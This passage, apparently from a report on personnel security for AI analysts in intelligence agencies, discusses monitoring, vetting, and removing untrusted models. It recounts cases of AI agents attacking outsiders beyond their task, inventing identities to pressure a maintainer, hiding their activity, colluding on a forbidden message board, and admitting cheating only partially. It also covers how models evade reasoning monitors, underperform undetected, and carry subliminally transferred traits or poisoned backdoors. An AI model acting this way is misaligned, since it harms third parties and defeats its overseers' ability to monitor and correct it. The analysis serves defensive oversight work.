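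A log can record every action an AI analyst takes, which no workplace system could have done for Montes. But the agency has to build the log, and the log shows which documents the model opened without showing how much each one influenced its answer.

AI control protocols resemble monitoring more than any other layer of personnel security, because both try to catch harmful acts by someone or something that already has access. Monitoring programmes for human staff also rely on motive, deterrence and colleagues' judgment. Colleagues' judgment can still help with an AI analyst if the officers who read its work every day know where to report anything odd and expect somebody to act on their reports.

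### Unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people during one of its cybersecurity exercises. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the exercise. In the most serious, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the person who maintained it.

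| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of 43 runs, about one in five, but this is a poor estimate of how often it would misbehave elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The conditions were also unusual, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against outsiders. The other five models' clean record also proves little, because 44 clean runs are compatible with a true rate of nearly 7%.

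The agents acted between 25 and 28 July. AISI noticed on the 28th, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI concedes that monitoring designed for the exercise could have caught the behaviour sooner. People outside the institute provided some of the scrutiny expected of watchful colleagues. A maintainer refused the malicious code, and a suspicious member of the public opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

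An ordinary network alert therefore exposed the agents, much as it might have exposed an employee. At least one of them also tried to hide what it had done, editing its earlier activity to look harmless when someone publicly challenged its code.

### Disloyalty or overeagerness

According to AISI, the agents were trying to finish the exercise, and deception emerged as a by-product. The security writer Bruce Schneier takes a similar view in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), calling it "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted by means the wisher never wanted.

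The exercise itself may also have contributed to the rule-breaking. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. The criticism of "rotten apples" applies here, because an impossible task is a kind of outside pressure. But some agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed, so better instructions would not have prevented every violation.

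Anthropic studied four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during the company's own evaluations. It found recklessness and biased reasoning, but no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. It had initially described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic later withdrew that account and said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what a model believed from what the model wrote.

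The main evidence against an innocent misunderstanding comes from AISI's follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers simulated the moment before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would cause harm and was out of scope. But when allowed to continue the task, it attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits.

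Six of the seven models in that experiment frequently attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models.

The researchers then added a section to the summary that told the model not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples, which is alarming, but it obeyed in the other 22. This is some evidence for overeagerness, because a spy would be unlikely to stop when someone repeated the rule. The evidence is not conclusive, because models may also behave better when they recognise a simulation.

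Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed an attack in 29.2% of AISI's later simulated runs. The model often asked for permission first, which a disloyal employee would have little reason to do, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

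On the present evidence, overeagerness explains these cases better than disloyalty, because every known action served the task and no outside party gained anything. An insider-threat programme covers both, since it does not require intent, but they call for different inquiries. If the problem is overeagerness, investigators should look at other difficult tasks and vague instructions. If it is disloyalty, they should check whether the model's errors keep favouring particular subjects or countries.

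An overeager AI analyst asked whether a ship left port might find nothing in its own databases. It could then search another compartment's index and justify this by writing that the restriction surely did not apply to such a minor question.

### How far to trust written reasoning

Many current models write out their working, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. Insider-threat offices have never had anything like it for employees. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) recommends monitoring it for signs of an intent to misbehave, but warns that this opportunity could be fragile.

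Monitoring a model's written reasoning has become less dependable. One measure is how often a model succeeds when told to change what it writes in its reasoning, such as by leaving out a particular word. A model that does this easily could also leave out something incriminating. In March 2026, Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* reported success rates between 0.1% and 15.4% for 13 models. Six months later, OpenAI's tests found a success rate of 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra when its reasoning ran to several hundred words, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*.

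Another measure is how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. AISI reported in December that Astra solved mathematics problems this way that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the previous best (figures from 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report). Choosing ten cables from 400 may take much less reasoning, so an AI analyst could leave out a report without writing down why.

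OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes complete sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring.

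OpenAI also reports that Astra is better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, OpenAI's monitors raised about half as many serious flags for Astra. The difference may reflect better behaviour, but a model that is harder to monitor would also produce fewer flags, even if its behaviour had not improved. Telling these explanations apart would require a check that does not depend on the same monitors, such as people examining a random sample of actions.

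In newer work, researchers expect the trend to continue. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent, though it describes its measures as imperfect proxies. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that AISI's tests show several properties that monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

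Written reasoning can still reveal misconduct that isn't visible in a model's output. AISI found that one earlier Claude model was significantly more likely than others to produce output that was misleading when compared with its reasoning. Asking a model afterwards what it did is a poor substitute for reading its reasoning. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes an AISI study that ran five models 475 times each and found that all five cheated. When asked, they named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. AISI did not conclude that they were trying to deceive anyone, and some may have misunderstood the rules.

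A persuasive explanation can also mislead the monitor. Anthropic found in tests that new monitors that read models' reasoning after the event would have missed the most serious of its four incidents, because they too accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. Its live monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught such behaviour reliably.

An agency should treat an AI analyst's written reasoning as investigators treat a suspect's account. An admission is strong evidence and justifies an inquiry, but an innocent explanation is weak evidence, so the agency should never close an alert raised by the model's actions on that basis alone.

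### Two thousand alerts a day

Suppose an agency runs 1,000 instances of an AI analyst, each taking 2,000 actions a day, and its monitoring software flags 0.1% of those actions. That produces 2,000 alerts a day. Reviewing them at ten minutes each takes 333 hours, or about 42 eight-hour shifts. If the instances work every day of the year, the agency needs about 66 full-time reviewers, allowing for the reviewers' days off.

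The work would also be very dull. Each reviewer would handle 48 alerts in a shift. If 10 of the day's 2,000 were real, she would see one about every four shifts, and after a hundred false alarms she might easily dismiss it.

Grouping the daily alerts by instance helps. Each instance sets off two a day on average, so a single alert is weak evidence about it. But if false alarms occur at random, any of the 1,000 instances would set off ten or more in a day only about once in three weeks. Reviewers could start with instances that reach that number. AISI's 19 actions were clustered in this way, mostly in one agent's sustained activity. Grouping would still not distinguish a single quiet disclosure from the false alarms.

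Most of the sorting of an AI analyst's activity records will have to be automated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes using one advanced model to monitor another as typical practice. Anthropic's search for further incidents, for example, covered about 481 million records of model activity, and a simple first scan still left 9.2 million for closer review. People spending ten minutes on each would have needed about 830 working years, so Anthropic had Claude do it. Claude was reviewing closely related models, whose blind spots it may share. An earlier AI-driven search had missed the records that contained the fourth incident.

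Giving the reviewing model more information can make it miss more violations. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a newer version of Astra reviewed simulated runs in which the original had broken the rules. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the log of actions, and 51% when it also saw the full written reasoning. OpenAI has not published the number of runs or explained the difference, so the exact figures deserve caution. They still suggest having one reviewer judge the actions before any person or model reads the reasoning.

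If a triage model dismisses 95% of the 2,000 alerts in the example, people have 100 left to review, which is about two shifts of work. The model would also dismiss about 2 of the 10 real alerts if it misses 19% of them, or about 5 if it misses 51%.

The agency can check for this by having one more person read 48 randomly chosen dismissed alerts each day. If 5 of the 1,900 alerts that the model dismissed were real, she would have a 12% chance of reading at least one on a given day and an 83% chance over two weeks. This works only if she recognises a real alert when she reads it.

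AI developers have not solved the workload problem either. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that OpenAI uses several layers of automated review, but that outside its most advanced training work the alerts reach staff only during office hours. Anthropic sampled 0.2% of the part of its traffic where its cybersecurity incidents occurred, so any single harmful act there had a 1 in 500 chance of being read.

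Reviewing alerts only during office hours works less well for AI insiders than for human ones, because an AI can keep working while the office is closed. If an alert arrives at six on a Friday evening and waits until nine on Monday, an instance taking 2,000 actions a day will have taken more than 5,000 more. The monitoring software should therefore be able to pause an instance until someone arrives, since a mistaken pause loses only a few hours' work.

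### Slanted selection and framing

The harm most specific to an analyst, a misleading selection of evidence, may produce no alerts. Suppose an AI analyst reads 400 cables about a border dispute, and 30 of them suggest that an attack is coming. Its one-page summary cites two of those 30 and eight reassuring cables. Monitoring designed to catch theft would find nothing wrong, because every sentence is accurate, the model was authorised to open every cable, and the summary went to the right reader.

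Graves considers this the more serious danger, and it need not come from a planted loyalty. She asks, for example, whether a model trained on many stories of doom from the internet would treat them as evidence about the future.

An agency can start with a complete action log, which can show which reports the model read but did not use. It could then compare the model's choices across several hundred summaries. If the model used 40% of the reports favourable to one country and 25% of the unfavourable ones, someone should find out why. The unfavourable reports may have come from worse sources, in which case the model was right to leave out more of them. To rule that out, the agency has to test the model on the same evidence with only the country changed.

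### A paired test with the countries exchanged

The test needs a set of old cases in which two countries could plausibly swap roles. In one case, Country A moves two brigades to its border with Country B, a diplomat calls the move an exercise, and an intercept mentions field hospitals. The tester writes a second version in which B moves the brigades towards A, and changes the leaders, towns and weapons to match. The tester then gives each version to a fresh instance of the model that has no memory of the other version. Because the model's answers vary between runs, the tester runs each version several times and averages the results.

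The tester then compares two things: the probability of attack that the model gives, and the reports it keeps in its summary. Here are some invented results for 200 pairs:

- The model puts the chance of attack at 46% on average when A moves the troops and 40% when B does. If the differences between paired answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is 20/√200, or about 1.4 points. The 95% interval for the true difference runs from about 3 to 9 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.
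- In 30 pairs, the model keeps the most important warning in one version and drops it in the other. It drops the warning about B in 22 of these and the warning about A in 8. If the country made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1 time in 60.

These results would show that the country's name affects the model's judgments when the reporting is otherwise the same, but not that the effect is improper, because an honest analyst also uses what she knows about a country's past. Suppose the reporting in the brigade case is four times as likely if an attack is coming as if it is not. If, based on their history, A has a 10% chance of attacking in such a crisis and B has a 5% chance, the correct estimates are 31% for A and 17% for B. This gap involves no bias, and it is much larger than the one in the invented results.

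Dropped warnings are harder to excuse, because a reader needs to see an important warning whichever country it concerns, even if she decides an attack is unlikely. An agency should therefore give more weight to what the model leaves out than to differences in its probabilities. It could also give some of the pairs to experienced human analysts. If their probabilities show the same gap but they keep the warnings in both versions, the agency should investigate how the model chooses what to include.

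The model could still be slanted even if the test found no difference. With 200 pairs and the same spread of answers, the test could easily miss a slant of one or two points, which might still matter across thousands of summaries. The model may detect from the odd geography that it is being tested. It may also be slanted only on one disputed island that none of the 200 cases mentions.

Swapping the countries also cannot reveal an error that affects both equally. If a model assumes that no state attacks before it has air superiority, as Israeli analysts did of Egypt in 1973, it will underrate the danger from both A and B, and its judgments will match in every pair. To find such an assumption, the tester has to keep the countries the same and change the evidence, for example by adding a report that one side now has the aircraft it lacked, and see how much the judgment changes.

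## Securing many copies of one model

The Israeli analysts who misjudged Egypt in 1973 made the same mistake because they shared one assumption. Copies of a model share almost everything, which undermines all five layers of personnel security, because those layers assume that analysts have separate histories. Human analysts grew up in different families, owe money to different banks and resent different bosses, so an agency that catches one spy learns little about the spy's colleagues.

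If one copy of a model has a planted loyalty in its weights, all the other copies have it too. One person's disloyalty is weaker evidence about that person's colleagues. Kim Philby belonged to a ring of five Soviet spies who had all studied at Cambridge, so anyone who caught one had good reason to investigate his friends. But most of their colleagues in the British government were not involved.

| Layer | How separate histories help | What happens with copies |
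|---|---|---|
| Adjudication | A mistaken approval admits one disloyal person | A mistaken approval admits every copy |
| Continuous evaluation | An alert concerns one person | An alert may concern every copy |
| Need-to-know | A spy exposes only his or her own compartments | The copies in every compartment may be disloyal at once |
| Two-person rule | A foreign service has to recruit both people | Tampering with one set of weights corrupts both |
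| Monitoring | A spy may behave differently from colleagues | The colleagues behave in the same way |

Some protections disappear altogether when every analyst is a copy of one model. Monitoring software flags departures from the usual pattern, so it won't flag the omission if every copy drops the same kind of report. The agency also loses the honest colleague who notices something odd, and a foreign service no longer risks approaching someone who will report the approach.

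### One expected traitor in a thousand

If 1,000 human analysts each have an independent 0.1% chance of being disloyal, the workforce will contain one disloyal analyst on average. The average is the same for 1,000 copies of a model that has a 0.1% chance of being disloyal, but the copies will either all be loyal or all be disloyal, while the human workforce will almost certainly contain a handful of disloyal analysts at most.

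| Number disloyal | 1,000 people | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 36.8% | 0% |
| 2 | 18.4% | 0% |
| 3 to 999 | 8.0% | 0% |
| All 1,000 | Practically 0% | 0.1% |

The human agency has a 63% chance of employing at least one traitor, since 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.63. It can expect a few spies and plan to limit what each can do. The agency that uses copies of one model will almost certainly have none, but it has a 1 in 1,000 chance that its whole workforce is disloyal.

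Experience is a poor guide to a risk of this kind. If the agency adopts a new, unrelated model every year for ten years, and each has a 0.1% chance of being disloyal, it has a 99% chance of never having a disloyal one. If the risk were 1% per model, it would still have a 90% chance, so ten clean years would not show officials that their precautions were excessive.

A thousand disloyal copies may also do more than a thousand times the harm of one. When one analyst slants a brief about a border dispute, colleagues who know the subject can object, and the minister may hear both views. If every analyst on the subject slants the brief in the same direction, the minister hears only that view, and it looks like a consensus.

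An AI control protocol can allow for this more easily than adjudication can, because its designers can treat all the copies as untrustworthy together.

### How copies come to differ

Copies diverge in use, although the calculation treats them as identical. One instance may read a cable that contains hidden instructions, and another may have a misleading note from last month in its memory. Such problems affect instances separately, much as debt or a grievance affects one officer.

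Suppose the risk is split evenly between a 0.05% chance of a flaw in the weights, which every copy shares, and a separate 0.05% chance for each instance that something it has read or stored makes it disloyal. The expected number of disloyal instances is still about one, but there is now a 61% chance that none is disloyal, a 39% chance that some but not all are, and a 0.05% chance that all are.

If the agency then finds one disloyal instance, there is about a 50% chance under these assumptions that the cause is in the weights and therefore in every other copy. If it found one disloyal human analyst, and analysts were independent, the chance that any other analyst was disloyal would still be 0.1%. Investigators therefore need to find the cause before they do much else. They can give the same documents to a fresh instance with no memory, then remove the documents one at a time. If the behaviour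 stops when a particular cable is missing, that cable probably caused it, though a flaw in the weights may have made the model respond to the cable.

A shared flaw can also look like an individual one. If a planted loyalty concerns one disputed island and only 20 of the 1,000 instances work on that region, the agency will see at most 20 instances misbehave. It might replace those 20 with fresh copies, which would have the same loyalty.

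### How traits pass between related models

The simplest way for a defect to spread is through a shared base model. Developers build many products from one base, and a flaw in it can survive in all of them. They also train models on text written by other models, which is cheap and often works well but can pass on traits that aren't apparent in the text.

Cloud, Le and colleagues demonstrated this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that was not a number, then trained a student model on what remained. The student began to name owls as its favourite animal. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the preference transferred when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

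*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises the mathematical explanation proposed by Cloud and colleagues, which is that two models that start with the same weights respond to training in related ways. Training that moves the student towards the teacher's numbers therefore tends to move it towards the teacher's other traits.

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether more complicated traits could be passed on in the same way. In one experiment, they trained a Qwen model to count the letters in a list of words. It then answered 11,000 requests, from which they had removed anything to do with counting or spelling. A fresh copy of the original model, trained on those answers, improved from 27.3% to 44.1% at counting letters. A control copy, trained on the original model's answers to the same requests, scored 26.6%.

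They also trained a student from a different base model, Nvidia's Nemotron, on the teacher's answers. It scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. Nemotron could learn the task, since it reached 80.9% when the researchers taught it directly.

Two more of their experiments are closer to what an agency would fear:

| Teacher's trait | Student's behaviour after training on numbers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
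| Answers in French when a request contains a woman's name | French in 23.5% of such requests | 0% when the request had a man's name or none |
| Cheats in a chess game that it cannot win honestly | Tried to cheat in 58.3% of games | 10.9% before training |

The rule about names is a harmless version of a backdoor, and the student learned it without seeing any names or French in training. In both experiments, the student learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to possible next words or numbers, which contain more information than finished text. The French rule still passed on through finished text alone, but this took 50 times as much data and the rate never rose above 17%. The researchers do not claim to have shown how much this matters in commercial training.

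### Doubts about trait transmission

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found the effect much more fragile. LoRA is a training method that uses less computing power because it adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In the paper's experiments, the effect was weak when the added set was very small or very large, and vanished when all the weights were trained. Tang and colleagues later produced the effect while training all the weights of a very small model, so LoRA cannot be the whole explanation.

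The effect also depended on the instructions. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, under a one-line instruction telling it that it was ChatGPT. With that instruction present, the model mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals. With no instruction, it did so in 13.0%, not far above the baseline of 8.9%. This dependence makes accidental spread less likely, but an auditor who tests the model under different instructions could find almost nothing.

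An auditor who knows what was wrong with the teacher may also test the student for the wrong trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 colour preferences and found that a student sometimes picked up a different trait more strongly than the teacher's own. If a model favours one foreign government, tests of related models should therefore cover other governments too. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify acquired traits from the changes that training made to the student's weights, without needing the training data.

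### How far a separate lineage protects

The evidence on unrelated models is mixed. Tang and colleagues tested small models that differed in their starting weights, their training data or both. When a student model learned from another model's finished text, it developed a stronger preference than any control in 97% of runs between copies of one model, and the typical rise in those runs was 35 percentage points. Between models of the same design that differed in starting weights and the order of their training data, this happened in 19% of runs, and the typical rise was less than one point.

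The advantage of a separate lineage was much less clear when students learned from the teacher's probabilities. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Removing animal words from the calculation sharply reduced the effect, so much of it came through the probabilities for those words.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found no transmission when larger Qwen and OLMo models were trained on numbers generated by each other. A Qwen model trained on numbers from an OLMo model that favoured cats named cats in 1.2% of its answers, compared with 2.0% before training. This research mostly concerns favourite animals, and a political loyalty might spread more or less easily.

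Traits probably pass most easily between models from the same company. A developer can train a small model on the full probabilities of its own large model, while a competitor usually sees only the text that the large model writes. A lineage record that names only the base model could omit the most important connection, so the record should list every model whose output helped to train the candidate and state whether the developer used text or probabilities.

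### Data poisoning as mass recruitment

A hostile intelligence service might also plant the defect deliberately through data poisoning, which means inserting harmful examples into a model's training data. This is the nearest equivalent to recruiting a human agent, except that one successful attack compromises every copy of the model.

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment in which a few hundred poisoned training documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in a model. The number was about the same for the smallest and largest models they tried, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much text. Many people had expected an attacker to need a fixed share of the training data, which would become impractical as models grew.

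The backdoor only made the models write nonsense, and even the largest model was small by commercial standards. The experiment does not show that a subtle loyalty would be as easy to plant, or that it would survive later training meant to make a model helpful and safe.

Checking a random sample of the training data may miss the poisoned documents. If there are 300 among a billion, an auditor who reads 10,000 at random has about a 0.3% chance of seeing any of them. Lamerton and Roger's data check worked on datasets in which at least 3% of the examples were poisoned. An agency would do better to find out where each part of the data came from and concentrate its checks on the parts that outsiders could have changed.

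Poisoning a model can achieve more for the effort than running a spy. Cuba's 16 years of work with Ana Montes gave it one analyst, whereas a poisoned model could give an adversary a compromised analyst in every office that uses it.

However, the attacker gives up much of the control a human spy offers. Montes could answer new questions, warn her handlers and stop when she felt unsafe. A poisoner has to choose the model's loyalty before training begins, may never learn whether the poisoning worked, and cannot easily change the loyalty when policy changes. If investigators find the flaw in one copy, the attacker loses every copy.

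### How 1,200 agents acted together

Martin and Mercer wrote in 2025 that AI systems dealt with their human users but generally not with each other. They distinguished teamwork that people assign from actively seeking social contact, which they saw as a human trait. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 makes that distinction seem less reliable.

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity exercises and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some of the exercises were unintentionally impossible. According to METR, agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for each other. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using an improvised message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and the roughly 700 attackers were among them.

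About 95% of the agents involved were instances of one internal research model, and most of the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents divided up the work, and one of them issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR examined at random, 9 had received work that originated with that agent. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks by running experiments that might help the group. Other agents had recruited them to do this, sometimes putting considerable pressure on them.

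A shared history may help explain the cooperation. OpenAI says the research model was in training while there was an earlier message board that agents had begun using in May without permission. Every instance would have any habit the model learned there. OpenAI also lets agents delegate work to each other in some of its training and testing, and one researcher suggested to METR that this training could explain some of the behaviour.

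The agents also influenced one another directly. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OpenAI listed "agents adopting goals from one another" as one of four causes of the incident. Copies can therefore misbehave as a group even if each would have behaved well alone.

### Peer reporting among copies

METR identified 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in, which is the most troubling figure for personnel security. The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected the results to be useful to the group and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

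At least one agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it, but no agent's objection stopped the attack. An internal team at OpenAI had seen the earlier message board in May. A monitoring alert on 27 June led staff to the board again, but the on-call team advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. OpenAI did not detect the suspicious activity connected with the attack until 19 July, six days after the attack ended. According to Fortune (2026), the company apparently did not know that its agents had broken into another firm until Hugging Face announced the breach.

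An agency should therefore not count on copies to report each other. People are unreliable at this too. Three of Jack Teixeira's colleagues knew they should make a full report about him and chose not to. But they had separate reasons, and one of them might have decided otherwise. If copies share a disposition to help their peers, adding more of them may increase the number that take part in misconduct without adding any that would report it.

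We cannot tell from the incident how often copies would report misconduct if asked. The instructions METR describes were about how to solve the exercises, so the incident did not test a reporting scheme. The 90% figure also covers only agents that had already spent hours on a forbidden message board. The 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of all the agents running, and many of the others may never have found the board.

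The incident also cannot show how much of the cooperation came from shared weights. The agents were in a similar situation too, since many had impossible tasks and all expected the same scorer to judge them. Instances of a second model also joined in. To separate these causes, researchers would have to compare groups of copies with groups that mix models in the same situation.

An agency could run a small version of that experiment before deployment. It would place a fresh instance among simulated colleagues that break a rule, give it a clear way to alert a person, and count how often it does so. The colleagues should be copies of the instance in some trials and a different model in others. If the instance reports the different model in 80% of trials and its copies in 30%, the agency will know not to rely on it to monitor copies of itself.

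The investigation had the same weakness as the workforce it examined, because METR had to give much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR had about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of words long, and only six days at OpenAI's offices. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case it failed to make clear that a plainly deceptive act was deceptive, and a second instance defended the act partly because other agents on the board had approved it. METR found no sign that Sol lied, but was not confident it would have noticed if Sol had. An agency should arrange in advance for a model from another lineage to do this work.

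### What copies make easier

Copies also have security advantages over people. For example, a test of one copy applies to every identical copy. A top-secret investigation cost about $5,600 in 2018, so vetting 1,000 people at that price would cost $5.6 million. If 1,000 copies share one set of weights, an agency could spend the same money auditing those weights far more thoroughly than it could investigate a person.

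The agency can also pool evidence from all the copies. Suppose a model leaks a restricted detail once in every 100,000 tasks. An officer with the same fault who wrote 300 reports a year would leak one about every 333 years, so nobody would see a pattern. A thousand copies that together handled a million tasks a year would leak about ten. Reviewers who compared those ten cases might find that all involved the same kind of request.

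Compartments make such comparisons harder because someone has to see incidents from all of them. The agency can reduce the problem by having each compartment report only the type of incident, the configuration and a short description without secrets. A few people with wide access could then examine the details when several compartments report something similar.

Once the agency understands a fault, it can correct every copy at the same time, whereas the FBI's discovery of Robert Hanssen did not make anyone else more loyal. Graves argues that access to a model's workings raises the standard of care, because an institution that chose not to inspect a system it trusted will find that choice hard to defend later.

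Investigators may lose the chance to question a suspect model. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to it. That was a sensible precaution, but it prevented METR from questioning the model that had done most of the damage. An agency should decide beforehand who may run a suspect model for investigation, and on which isolated machines.

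### Dividing the workforce among lineages

An agency can reduce the risk that all its instances are disloyal for the same reason by dividing its work among several models. If it splits 1,000 instances equally among several lineages, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being disloyal, the expected number of disloyal instances is still one, the same as with a single lineage. It becomes more likely that some instances are disloyal, but much less likely that all of them are.

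| Number of lineages | Chance that at least one is disloyal | Instances affected if one is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.2% | 500 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 250 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 100 |

Using more model lineages makes it more likely that at least one is disloyal, but much less likely that all of them are. Ten lineages are therefore worse than one at protecting secrets they can all read, because a single disloyal lineage is enough to leak them, but better at guarding against slanted analysis, because the other nine can disagree with a disloyal one.

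The agency can get some of both benefits by giving most compartments a single lineage each and assigning two or more only to subjects where a slanted judgment would do the most harm. When lineages disagree, a person still has to work out which is wrong.

Auditing costs limit how many lineages are worth using. If a fixed budget covers four lineages instead of one, each gets a quarter of the scrutiny. If that raises the chance of missing a planted loyalty in each lineage from 0.1% to 0.2%, the expected number of disloyal instances rises from one to two.

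The figures in the table also depend on the lineages being independent, which they never fully are. If half of each lineage's risk comes from something they all share, such as poisoned text on the public internet, the chance that every instance is disloyal is still about 0.05%, however many lineages the agency uses. The sources of risk that the lineages still share after a remedy therefore matter more than the number of products the agency buys.

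| Remedy | What it separates | What stays shared |
|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | Companies, their staff and usually the final training | Public text, perhaps a base model, and text written by each other's models |
| Separate lineages | Base weights and later training, including text from related models | Public text, the agency's reporting and the instructions it gives |
| Staggered updates | The moment at which a new flaw reaches each instance | Every flaw that the old and new versions have in common |
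| A retained human staff | Training and weights | The agency's reporting, and the models' drafts if the staff read them first |

Buying from several suppliers is the easiest remedy to put in a contract, but it is easy to overrate because different suppliers' models may still share a lineage. An agency that wants separate lineages has to ask for them explicitly and check the records.

An agency can stagger updates with little extra effort. It could give a new version to 50 of its 1,000 instances for a month and keep the rest on the old one. If the full workforce handles a million tasks a year, those 50 will handle about 4,200 in that month. If the new version commits a bad act once in every 1,000 tasks, there is a 98% chance that it will do so at least once during the trial, when it can affect only a twentieth of the work. If the rate is one in 10,000, the chance falls to 34%. A loyalty that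 appears only during a crisis would probably stay hidden. Staggering also prevents the agency from correcting every copy at once, so urgent security repairs need a faster route.

Human analysts have the least in common with the models, which is the best reason to keep some. They don't need to match the models' output. Three people on each of the 20 most important subjects would make a staff of 60, which most agencies could afford. They would work from the original reporting, write their own assessments several times a year, and compare them with what the models had written for readers. They could also keep essential work going if the agency had to withdraw every copy.

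This staff would need protection from the agency's own budget cuts. In most years its assessments would agree with the models', and a budget official could reasonably question the need for the 60 people. The staff could also lose its independence without any job cuts. If new analysts learn the job by editing models' drafts, then after ten years the agency's senior staff may never have analysed a subject in any other way.

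## Withdrawing access and assessing the damage

An agency needs its human staff most when it has to stop using a model. Agencies have long experience of removing people they no longer trust, and most of the steps they take have some counterpart for a model.

### How agencies remove a person

When an agency seriously suspects an officer, it must choose whether to restrict access openly or quietly. An open suspension stops further losses at once, but it warns the suspect, who may destroy evidence or flee. Investigators who want to catch a spy with a handler therefore leave most of the access in place and watch. Ana Montes stayed at work for about a year after DIA investigators matched her to the FBI's unknown agent. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate* (2005) calls that phase "a model of efficiency and effectiveness",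 but she had access to secrets throughout.

Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, entitles a person who loses a clearance to written reasons, a chance to reply and a personal appearance. The person can then appeal to a panel of at least three members, two of them from outside the security field. The agency head can withhold any of these steps if it would reveal secrets. Prosecution is a separate decision, and a plea bargain can be more useful to the agency than a trial because it can require the person to answer questions, as Montes did under hers until mid-2004.

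The damage assessment starts late and takes years. The Director of Central Intelligence ordered the one on Montes on 17 April 2002, four weeks after her guilty plea. He approved its terms in August, and the national counterintelligence office published it in January 2005, nearly three years after he ordered it. It focused on the classified and sensitive information she had put at risk between 1985 and 2001. The Inspector General began a separate review in October 2003 and found that officials had forgotten events and that offices might have thrown away paper records. After reading more than 250,000 pages, his team still could not say that it had every document it needed.

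### When to suspend a model, and how many copies

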